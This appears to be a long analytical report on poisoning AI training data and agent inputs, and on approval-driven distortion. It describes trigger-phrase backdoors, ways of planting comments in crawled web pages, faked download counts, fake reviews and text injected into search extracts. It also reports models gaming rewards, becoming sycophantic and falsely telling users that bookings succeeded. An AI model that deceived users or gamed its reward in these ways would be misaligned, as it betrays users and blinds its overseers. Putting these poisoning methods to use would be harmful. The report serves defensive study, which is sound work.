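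| Invented animal | Open | 5,000 of 10,000 | 16% |
| Fake financial news | Two options | 200 of 2,000 | 81%, up from 34% |
| Fake financial news | Two options | 100 of 10,100 | 73%, up from 34% |
| Insecure code | Two options | 200 of 2,000 | 53% |
| Insecure code | Open | 200 of 2,000 | 60% |

The range of 51% to 65% for the invented animal covers two versions of the attack. Picking between two options at random would give 50%, so the weaker version took the model from rejecting the claim almost every time to roughly chance level. The stronger version made it choose the claim somewhat more often than not. That is a large change for 200 examples, but it left the model far from reliably choosing the claim about wags.

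The attack on facts mostly failed when the model was asked open questions, which are closer to how people use a chatbot. With up to 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000, the model went back to its original answers about both the invented animals and the financial news. Even when half of a set of 10,000 examples was poisoned, only 16% of the answers contained the false claims.

Insecure code was easier to promote than a new fact, and appeared in 60% of answers to open questions. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the model had already been trained on such code, so feedback only had to make it more likely, whereas a new fact has to override what the model has learned.

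They describe the effects of DPO as comparable to those of KTO, but DPO's 11% is much closer to the original 5% than to KTO's 51%. DPO may be harder to poison in this way, although they tried it in only one set-up.

The most worrying result is for fake news, where adding ordinary feedback did little to weaken the attack. With 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time, even though only 1% of the data was poisoned.

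Hillel and colleagues hypothesise that this happens because every poisoned example pushes the model towards the same claim, so their effects add up, while ordinary feedback pushes it in directions almost unrelated to the claim. Ten thousand ratings of recipes, essays and bug fixes contain no information about whether share prices fell, so they don't push the model back.

The two-model ranking may have been different because all 1,000 honest votes were about the same question as the 100 false ones. If this hypothesis is right, a thousand honest ratings of answers about share prices would protect a model better than ten thousand on other subjects. The team didn't report a test of this prediction or measure which way the ratings pushed the model.

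They also didn't attack a commercial system. They used GPT-5 only to check whether a more capable model would produce the false claims, which it did 43% of the time, and never trained it on the ratings. Companies may have safeguards that the researchers couldn't assess. User ratings may count for less than other signals, as hearts did in the training of Meta's chatbot. But Meta's team over-sampled the replies with hearts, which would have amplified the effect of any fake hearts.

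### Number or share?

If diluting poisoned data with clean data does little, an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned examples whatever the size of the dataset. The largest test of this idea was on pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge collection of text.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text to create a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when a trigger phrase does. Each poisoned document contained the trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

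The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned models produced gibberish after the trigger but wrote normally without it. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The team found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an existing chat model. This time the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

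This fits how Hillel and colleagues explain their own results. The trigger was a phrase that almost never appears in ordinary text, so the clean data contained almost nothing that would teach the model to respond to it differently. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean text.

Backdoors of this kind are a narrow case, though. A forger who wants a model to recommend one brand of kettle has to compete with all the other data about kettles. Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours and say that more complex ones may need more data. They also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, and they report in an appendix that the backdoors they planted in pretraining didn't survive later fine-tuning. Earlier research found that backdoors could survive safety training in larger models, but those researchers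 had planted them at a later stage of training.

An attacker who wants to make a model worse in general faces a different problem. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared models trained on partly corrupted text with matching models trained on clean text. They measured how much worse the corrupted models were at predicting ordinary text, and found that the damage roughly followed

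damage ≈ *C* × ε<sup>*a*</sup>

where ε is the corrupted share of the training text, and *C* and *a* depend on the model and how long it has trained. Here the share matters, so an attacker would need more corrupted text to do the same damage in a larger dataset.

Simple theory predicts that the exponent *a* should be 2. A fully trained model is like a ball at the bottom of a bowl, where moving it slightly sideways raises it very little. If corrupting a share ε of the data moves the model a distance proportional to ε, the damage is proportional to ε², so halving the corrupted share would cut the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues measured exponents that weren't whole numbers, which they attribute to rare examples with unusually large influence on training.

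A small number of false records may not be enough to mislead a model in preference tuning. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that an attack that adds new preference data may take a large set of poisoned records.

### Getting false text into training data

These experiments put the poisoned text directly into the training data. A real attacker would have to get it into that data, and developers discard most of what they collect from the web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much poisoned text would reach the training data if someone posted it in the comments on ordinary web pages.

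They looked at 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments in their stored copies with short promotional questions and answers. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of these. Filters for language and quality, taken from an open training pipeline, kept 5.5% of the pages that remained. Multiplying the three figures gives the chance that an attempt on a random page would succeed:

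0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data. Most of these pages have no comments section, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments. Automated software could do that easily, but the estimate assumes that every site with comments would accept the post. The figure of 250 also comes from an experiment that used long passages of gibberish. The comments in this study averaged 37.5 words, and a filter might treat gibberish differently.

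Advertisements were not a workable way to get text into training data. Sites usually load them after the rest of the page, and the software that collects the text saves the page before they appear.

To test how the comments would affect a model, Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They then measured how often each model gave a statement favouring the promoted company a higher probability than the same statement with the names swapped.

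For the largest model, planted text making up 0.001% of the training data raised this figure from 52.5% to 63.7%. A hundred times as much planted text raised it only to 71.5%. The number of planted examples again seems to matter more than their share. The 65-million-parameter model trained with 0.01% planted text and the 709-million-parameter model trained with 0.001% received similar amounts of it, about 260,000 and 280,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Their preferences shifted by similar amounts, 9.5 and 11.1 percentage points.

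However, the number of comments required was much larger than 250. For the largest model, 0.001% of the training data was about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. If about 4% of posted comments reach the training data, as the estimate implies, an attacker would have to post about 250,000 comments.

Most of the effect also disappeared when the team fine-tuned the models on clean data to follow instructions. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The 1.3-billion-parameter model still had a preference of 54.0% for the promoted company, compared with 51.3% in a model trained without the planted text. When the planted text looked like ordinary prose, without labels marking the question and the answer, the shift in that model disappeared.

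## How engagement and approval distort genuine records

Even an honest thumbs-up shows only that a reply pleased someone at that moment, but developers who train on it usually want to know whether the reply helped that person.

### Value and pull

A simple model of the problem splits what people do into two parts:

observed response = lasting value + momentary pull

Lasting value is the benefit the person would still see in the reply on later reflection. Momentary pull is anything else in the reply that makes them respond now, such as flattery or a cliffhanger.

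Suppose someone shows a chatbot a business plan with a serious flaw. A candid reply that points out the flaw is worth 5 points to the user. A flattering reply that praises the plan and adds a few useful tips is worth 2. Each point of value adds ten percentage points to the share of users who approve, and the rest of the approval comes from pull.

| Reply | Lasting value | Approval due to value | Approval due to pull | Total approval |
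|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Candid | 5 | 50% | 10% | 60% |
| Flattering | 2 | 20% | 55% | 75% |

The developer sees only the last column, so training on approval favours the flattering reply.

Collecting more ratings makes this worse. The flattering reply comes out ahead about 80% of the time with 20 ratings of each reply, about 99% with 100, and practically always with 1,000. More ratings reduce random error but don't remove the 15-point gap in approval, which is real, so the developer becomes surer of the wrong choice. Filtering out fake ratings or duplicate voters wouldn't help, because there are none.

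### Why longer sessions can leave people worse off

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, develop this idea more fully for social media feeds. They compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loved the crisps or hopes someone will take the bowl away.

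In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user has an impulsive self and a forward-looking self, and the forward-looking self's preferences count as what the user really wants. While still interested in the feed, the user gets an average value *v* from each item and gives up *W*, the value of whatever else they could have done with the time. After each item, there is a probability 1 − *q* that they have had enough and will get nothing more from the feed. They may still continue, because each item has a probability *p* of hooking the impulsive self, which moves straight on to the next one. The probability *p* is called the content's "moreishness".

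A session therefore has two phases. The first lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and the user gains *v* − *W* from each. The second lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items, and the user loses *W* on each. Adding the phases together gives

average session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average benefit to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The forward-looking self can anticipate all this, and stays away if the average benefit would be negative. With *v* = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, making the content more moreish has these effects:

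| Moreishness *p* | Average session length (items) | Average benefit to the user |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness (the pull to keep consuming) varies, sessions are longest at the point where the user gets no net benefit. A platform that tracks only session length would therefore see steady improvement until its users abruptly quit.

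Better content can also lengthen sessions. If *p* stays at 0 and *q* rises from 0.8 to 8/9, people also watch nine items, but their benefit is 18 instead of 6. The platform can't tell from session length alone which change has happened.

The model assumes that the platform's only aim is to make its users happy. The damage comes from treating what people do as a direct measure of what they want, so it can occur even without greed. The model is theoretical and doesn't show how strongly any real feed tempts people to keep consuming.

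### Meta's hearts

Meta's training of a chatbot on heart reactions shows how a genuine signal can distort behaviour in a live product. The version that weighted hearts most heavily received 28% more of them, but it also said goodbye much more often. "Bye" appeared in 2.8% of its messages, compared with 2.0% for a version with a lighter weight and 0.72% for the baseline.

Han and colleagues traced this to their training data, in which messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. People tended to leave hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, which is also when a chatbot says goodbye. The reward model learned this association and applied it where a goodbye made no sense. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot, and the reward model scored a reply saying how nice it had been to chat above one asking how it could help. In others, the chatbot answered gibberish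 with repeated farewells.

Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Their replies were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but were not longer. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Average scores from the separate helpfulness model fell by 4% with the lighter weight on hearts and by 16% with the heavier one.

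The goodbyes are a slightly different problem from flattery. Users probably gave the original hearts for the whole conversation and just happened to attach them to the goodbye. Before training, a goodbye was a reasonable sign that a conversation had gone well, but it stopped being one once the chatbot learned to produce goodbyes to get hearts.

Users rarely give a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request, even when it is right to refuse, so the reward model sometimes penalised valid refusals. Filtering out such examples helped only slightly, so the team relied on the separate safety reward instead.

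### Cursor's live training

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, learns from people using it for real work. In each five-hour cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It then tests the new version and releases it if no results are significantly worse.

Jackson and colleagues report two ways in which the agent avoided bad scores without doing better work. One involved tool calls, which the agent has to write in the correct format to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so the agent could avoid a penalty on a hard task by making one. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, and the agent has a 20% chance of success. An honest attempt scores −0.6 on average, while an invalid call scores 0. Training therefore made invalid calls more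 common on tasks where the agent was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures. In this example, an invalid call would then score −1, so an honest attempt would be the better choice.

The other evasion was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits the agent made, and the agent wasn't penalized for code it didn't write, so it began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Some clarifying questions are useful, but the reward never discouraged asking another. Left alone, this would have sharply reduced how often the agent edited code. Cursor noticed the trend because it was monitoring the editing rate, and changed the reward.

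Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in simulation, because real users with work to do are less forgiving. That seems right for an agent that keeps asking questions instead of fixing a bug. The argument is weaker for flattery, since people who enjoy a reply have no reason to complain about it. Cursor caught the second evasion by tracking a metric other than the reward, which works only if someone has thought of the right metric.

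### OpenAI's withdrawn update

OpenAI described the sycophantic GPT-4o update in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update of 25 April 2025 included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, new ways of using memory, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

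Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test that specifically tracked sycophancy. It chose to trust the positive results over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. On the night of 27 April, the day before it began to withdraw the update, it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage.

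The live comparison was a weak check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If training raises approval by making a model more flattering, the flattery will also look like an improvement in a test of whether users like the model.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, take the episode as a sign that sycophancy is not an edge case. But OpenAI didn't say how much of the change came from thumbs ratings, and its account of the causes was preliminary. The episode is better evidence that user approval can hide a problem than that approval caused this one.

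### Training on simulated audiences

Researchers can follow the process more closely when they control the audience. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. They collected good and bad ratings, updated the model with KTO and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

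In one setting, users asked a model for help with a booking, and the booking tool failed where they couldn't see it. They tended to rate the model badly when it mentioned the error. After training, the model often told them the booking had gone through, or tried to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use, and the model learned to give it.

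Most real users presumably wouldn't reward that kind of encouragement, so the team also ran tests in which only a minority did. Even when 2% of users were open to manipulation, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It identified the manipulable users from their background descriptions, even when those descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

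This kind of targeting is hard to find with general tests. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 100 conversations would contain about two with vulnerable users. The model trained with that share of vulnerable users scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

Williams and colleagues used artificial users and picked settings where they expected trouble. They argue that the results matter if even a small fraction of real people give feedback in this way. That is plausible, but the experiment can't show how large that fraction is or whether a company's other safeguards would stop the behaviour.

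In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied models that compete for an audience. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Twenty simulated people compared two versions of each text, and the researchers trained the model on the version most of them preferred. In one variant, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what each person thought of the texts.

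They then compared each trained model with its original version. A score of 50% means the audience had no preference. The table shows how far above 50% the models trained with text feedback scored, and how often GPT-4o, acting as a judge, found false or misleading claims.

| Task and model | Gain over 50% (percentage points) | False or misleading texts before | After |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
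| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

In the best-known result, the Qwen model's social media posts gained 7.5% in engagement while their disinformation rate rose 188.6%, from 1.66% to 4.79%. On the same task, Llama's posts became more popular and less misleading. For sales and elections, the paper's abstract pairs gains and harms from different models or training methods, so a better guide is the table, which lists both for the same model and method.

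Some of the increases are also small. For Llama's sales pitches, it was about three more misleading pitches out of 1,024. Still, false claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. El and Zou also asked real people to compare Llama's sales pitches, and people chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. The simulated buyers' preferences therefore carried over to people to some extent, but this doesn't show that the false claims persuaded them.

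### What flattery does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, compared how often 11 AI models and human advisers told people they had acted well. The models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did. The team also collected 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer wasn't at fault in 51% of these cases.

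To test how this affects people, the team asked 800 participants to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed their actions or didn't. On a seven-point scale, those with the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. Yet they rated the chatbot's replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

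This resembles the invented business plan, but with real people instead of made-up numbers. Participants gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less inclined to reconcile.

It is less clear how much worse off the participants were. An apology isn't always the right response to a conflict, and the participants chose conflicts resembling four ambiguous scenarios. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions immediately afterwards, so nobody knows how many friendships suffered. They also took their human baseline from popular Reddit answers and professional columnists' advice, which may be blunter than what most people hear from friends.

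### How much approval can still tell a developer

Choosing replies by approval can still help users. Suppose the value and pull of a chatbot's possible replies vary independently and to the same extent. The reply with the most approval will then tend to be above average in both, so choosing it will usually help the user. Choosing it does harm when replies with more pull tend to have less value, such as when the most welcome answer is false.

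According to Kleinberg and colleagues, a platform that maximises engagement gives users nearly the greatest benefit available if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. Both conditions matter. Even when nothing is moreish, a long series of instructional videos may hold people for longer than one short video that answers their question, but be less useful to them.

Approval is therefore likely to be more useful when people can judge the result quickly. Someone who asks for working code can often see within minutes whether it runs. Anderson and colleagues accept immediate preferences as a reasonable target for coding, summarising and finding information. They are concerned about advice on relationships, habits and hard decisions, where the results may take weeks to appear.

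A developer that overrules what users say they like, based on its own view of what has lasting value, may be imposing its tastes on them. Anderson and colleagues propose an optional mode aimed at long-term well-being, in which users choose whether they want to be challenged, get a reason when the model disagrees, and can overrule the model. They concede that this doesn't remove all paternalism, since default settings and labels can also steer people.

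### Is a kind reply a sycophantic one?

Some tests for sycophancy may count ordinary tact as a fault. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) looks at four common signs of social sycophancy, including validating the user's feelings and being indirect. These signs overlap with what psychologists call conversational receptiveness, which means showing that one understands another person's view while remaining willing to disagree.

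Researchers took Reddit comments telling people they were in the wrong and had a language model rewrite them more receptively. The rewrites kept the original verdict in 97.9% of cases, yet scored as much more sycophantic on the tests. In a separate experiment, 200 people compared original replies with receptive rewrites. They rated the rewritten human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale and thought the person asking would be more likely to listen to them. Rewriting AI models' replies made a difference of only 0.13 points, probably because those replies were already more receptive. The same pattern held among participants who thought the person asking was in the wrong.

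In the simple model, some of what makes a reply pleasant counts as value, because criticism is more useful if the person listens to it. A developer who trained a model to avoid every sign of warmth could lower its sycophancy score and make its advice worse. But the experiment measured what people liked and what they expected others to do, so it too is partly a measure of approval.

Isley and colleagues also tested whether models changed their verdicts to suit the user. They presented each conflict once from the user's point of view and once in the third person. A score of 0.5 means the point of view made no difference overall, and a higher score means the model sided with the user more. Three recent models, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored between 0.47 and 0.50. The open model Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56.

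These findings don't overturn those of Cheng and colleagues, who counted explicit approval of what the user had done and ignored tone. A model that told everyone they had done nothing wrong would score 0.5 on the newer test, because its verdict would be the same in both versions. But the newer study gives a reason to treat Reddit's verdicts with caution. Even when both the top comment and a model judged the writer to be in the wrong, participants disagreed 27% of the time, so some of the 51% of cases in which models sided with the writer may have been reasonable differences of opinion.

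### Asking people later

The most direct remedy is to ask people what they think of a reply after its immediate appeal has worn off. Suppose that a month later, 80% of those who got the candid reply about their business plan are glad of it, compared with 40% of those who got the flattering one. Fifty answers from each group would almost certainly put the candid reply ahead, while a million thumbs ratings would not.

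Surveys produce far less data than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to check when engagement can be trusted. If changes that lengthen sessions tend to lower satisfaction, the platform should rely less on session length. It could also ask people how long they had wanted to stay. In the earlier example, users wanted to see five items and saw nine. The four extra items equal *p*/(1 − *p*), so the moreishness, *p*, is 0.8. Minimising unwanted time shouldn't be the platform's only goal, because people who never visit spend no unwanted time there.

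Kleinberg and colleagues offer this as theory, and many platform surveys ask users to judge a session or an item immediately. Anderson and colleagues recommend voluntary follow-ups days or weeks later, first to evaluate models and then, if the follow-ups prove reliable, to train them. Their proposal is also untested. They acknowledge that the answers may be sparse or biased and that collecting them raises privacy problems.

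Flattery may also affect how people answer a later survey. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot came away more convinced that they were right. If that belief lasts, they may still be grateful for the bad advice a month later. A survey can detect regret only in people who have found out that something went wrong.

### Measuring outcomes that last

Another option is to measure outcomes instead of opinions. Cursor tracks whether the agent's edits persist in a user's code. In a live comparison, a version of Composer improved through real-time training did 2.28% better on this measure, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The improvement is modest but encouraging, since people often remove code that doesn't work, though a bad edit can survive if nobody notices it.

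Personal advice has no equally convenient measure. Anderson and colleagues describe someone who repeatedly asks a chatbot about a romantic interest's mixed signals. The most comforting answer each time is that the other person is probably just busy. No single reply is clearly wrong, but after several weeks the reassurance may have kept the user from facing the obvious. To penalise this, a developer would have to compare whole series of conversations by how they turned out, which Anderson and colleagues call the most resource-intensive of their options. Options that need fewer resources include training a model to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation, or scoring each reply for signs that psychologists link to well-being, though someone would first have to check that those signs predict good outcomes.

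Delaying a user's rating doesn't make it safe to optimise. In one of Williams and colleagues' settings, simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, then acted and rated the rest of the conversation. The researchers set up the simulation so that users who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings. Training made the model more likely to encourage users to go ahead, for example by leaving out the risks. The researchers admit that the set-up was unrealistic, but it shows that a delayed rating can reward a model for influencing the person who gives it.

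### Limiting what approval can buy

A developer can also keep approval as a goal but limit how much is sacrificed to get it. The mildest way to do this is to give approval less weight. Meta's lighter weighting still increased hearts by 9.7%, with a smaller loss of helpfulness and no sign of the repetitive farewells.

Han and colleagues suggest a stricter version for future work that optimises for hearts only among replies that score highly for helpfulness. In the business plan example, suppose a helpfulness model correctly scores the candid reply 5 and the flattering one 2. If the developer adds *w* points for each percentage point of approval, the candid reply scores 5 + 60*w* and the flattering one 2 + 75*w*, so the flattering reply wins whenever *w* is above 0.2. If the developer instead requires a helpfulness score of at least 4, the flattering reply is excluded whatever the value of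 *w*.

Han and colleagues didn't test this, and it depends on the helpfulness model scoring replies accurately. If that model also overrates flattery and gives the second reply a 4, the reply will pass the rule. Training will still favour the most engaging of the replies that pass.

Williams and colleagues tested a related safeguard, in which a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data. It often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which was harder to detect. Mixing in ordinary safety data was not very effective, even when it made up to 75% of the training data. It still improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer might have believed the problem was solved.

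Isley and colleagues got better results by separating the verdict from the wording. When they told Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash to be more receptive, the models also sided with users more, and their scores rose to 0.56 and 0.54. They then had each model write its answer first and use a tool to rephrase it without changing the verdict. This made the replies considerably more receptive, while the scores stayed at 0.48 and 0.50. They tried the method only on moral advice, and it changes how a model answers, not how it is trained. A developer who wanted to train on approval could use the same idea by asking users to rate different wordings of the same verdict, so that a model couldn't earn a better rating by changing the verdict.

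## How false ratings and reviews mislead agents while they work

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to arrange a meeting in Google Calendar, and the agent has no skill for the job. It searches a registry, gets a ranked list of skills, compares their download counts and ratings, then installs and runs one. A false record can affect each of these steps as soon as the agent reads it, without any retraining.

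### Reaching the top of the search results

ClawHub, the registry of skills for OpenClaw, places skills with more downloads higher in its search results, according to the security company Silverfort's *Hijacking trust*. As a demonstration, a security researcher named O'Reilly published a skill containing a backdoor and used a flaw in the site to push its download count past 4,000. He says in The Stack's *a backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral clawdbot moltbot* that the site didn't limit the rate of downloads or check whether the same person was downloading repeatedly.

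Silverfort also found a way to inflate download counts on ClawHub. It published a skill for connecting an agent to Microsoft Outlook, with hidden code that sent out a small amount of data. VPN Central's *ClawHub flaw let attackers fake download counts* reports that the skill reached first place in its category and ran about 3,900 times in six days, across more than 50 cities. The figures are Silverfort's own, and they don't show how often a person chose the skill and how often an agent did. But OpenClaw agents search the registry too, and downloads affect each result's score.

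False records can also lead to genuine ones. Some of those 3,900 runs presumably followed real downloads, each of which would add to the skill's download count. If the registry later removed every fake download, the skill would still keep the real ones that the fakes had attracted.

After reports of malicious skills in February 2026, ClawHub added two scanners that check what a skill contains, according to Unit 42, a security research group. Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that the site hadn't blocked, including one that evaded both scanners with an oversized file. The scanners also don't check whether a skill's downloads are real, so a harmless but useless skill with 4,000 fake downloads would pass.

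A high place in the results matters because agents often consider only a few options. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft built partly to study manipulation, such as fake credentials. Customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and place orders. When the search supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. They did worse with an ordinary search that returned ten results per page, and longer lists tended to make the outcome worse still. Most models contacted only a small number of businesses, however many the search returned. If businesses with faked popularity fill the first few places, honest options further down the list may therefore be of little help.

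Allouah and colleagues measured the effect of position in their mock shop. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time, and about five times as often when the same product was in the middle of the top row. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. The preference for the top remained when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain list of product data.

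### What 25 fake reviews can buy

The mock shop also makes it possible to estimate the effect of a batch of fake reviews. Allouah and colleagues fitted a formula much like Bradley–Terry, but for a choice among eight products. If a seller raises a product's average rating by *d* stars and its number of reviews from *N* to *M*, the odds that the agent picks it are multiplied by

exp(*bd*) × (*M*/*N*)<sup>*c*</sup>

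where *b* and *c* measure how strongly a particular model responds to ratings and to review counts. For GPT-4.1, *b* is 8.3 and *c* is 0.739.

Suppose a kettle has 100 reviews averaging 4.5 stars. Adding 25 fake five-star reviews raises the average to 4.6. If an agent would previously have picked the kettle 10% of the time, the formula gives these new chances:

| Model | *b* | *c* | Chance of picking the kettle |
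|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.913 | 0.415 | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.388 | 0.501 | 18% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.300 | 0.739 | 23% |

A kettle with 10,000 honest reviews would need 2,500 fake ones for the same effect. Sellers of new products therefore have the most to gain from a small batch of fake reviews.

With Claude and Gemini, an "Overall Pick" badge, which looks like the shop's own endorsement, helped a product more than those 25 reviews. It raised a 10% chance of being chosen to 24.3% with Claude and 42.6% with Gemini. With GPT-4.1 it raised the chance to 19.9%, slightly less than the reviews would. A "Sponsored" label lowered the 10% chance to between 7.9% and 8.9%. If a marketplace awards its badges partly on ratings or sales, a fake review could help a product through both its rating and the badge.

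The agents didn't always act on small differences. When one listing had a rating 0.1 stars higher than several otherwise identical ones, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time. The shop showed only summary numbers, with no review text, so the experiment can't show whether an agent would become suspicious if it found 25 reviews that used the same phrases.

### Thirteen words in a search result

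Some agents read what people write as well as counting their votes. A deep-research agent takes a question, runs many web searches and writes a report with sources. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) tested whether a short addition to a page that anyone can edit or comment on could change these reports.

Researchers gave 176 questions on 11 topics to three openly available systems, all running on the small model GPT-4o-mini. Sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia supplied 17% to 23% of the pages the systems retrieved. Some pages came up repeatedly, including a YouTube video that one system retrieved for 11 questions comparing products. A forger who can find a page that agents often use for a topic therefore doesn't need to predict a user's exact question.

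For each system and topic, the team chose the user-written page that the system had retrieved most often. To promote something that didn't exist, their software intercepted the search results and added about 13 words to the short extract shown for that page. In one case, the added text was a recommendation for an invented restaurant called Sol Azteca. The agent's report described it as highly recommended for Mexican food near Austin, citing a Reddit page.

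The attack can work only if the agent retrieves the altered page, so its overall success rate is

*P*(retrieved) × *P*(mentioned, given that it was retrieved)

| System | Altered page retrieved | Invented name mentioned, if retrieved | Invented name mentioned, all runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

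The paper's headline range of 38% to 51% comes from the middle column. Across all runs, the invented name appeared in 22% to 37% of reports.

Even these figures depend on the search engine including the forger's words in its extract, which he can't control. The team therefore ran a second test, adding about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads and targeting three pages per topic. The systems mentioned the invented name in 18% to 31% of reports, although the planted text made up no more than 4% of what they retrieved. Both tests still gave the attacker an advantage, because the researchers chose their pages by watching the agents' own searches. An outsider would have to work from an ordinary search engine.

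Some claims were easier to plant than others. An invented roadside assistance company did well with all three systems, but an invented cryptocurrency did badly, and STORM never mentioned it even after retrieving the altered page.

Moderators of online forums about health supplements later said that people were already trying to plant material of this kind. In response, the team tested Co-STORM on 460 questions adapted from such forums. In 46 cases (10%), its reports mentioned a compound that doesn't exist.

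The team checked which pages commercial systems cited but didn't attack those systems, because that would have meant posting falsehoods on the live web. User-written pages supplied 12.1% of citations from Gemini Deep Research but only three of 748 from OpenAI Deep Research. OpenAI's system may be much less exposed, though a system can read a page without citing it.

The planted text was difficult to filter out. One common method discards text to which a language model assigns a low probability, but the planted text was more fluent than typical comments, so the filter would tend to remove genuine comments instead. Blocking all the user-written sites stopped the attack and lowered an automatic quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. However, the researchers warn that this score is poor at detecting the loss of first-hand advice. That loss could matter a lot for a question such as how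 to cancel a broadband contract, where other customers may know more than the company discloses on its website.

### A public reputation system for agents

A registry designed for agents could in principle offer better evidence than a Reddit thread. ERC-8004 is a standard for such registries on public blockchains, which are shared ledgers that anyone can read and, for a fee, add to. It launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026 to help agents decide whether to deal with unfamiliar agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how well it works.

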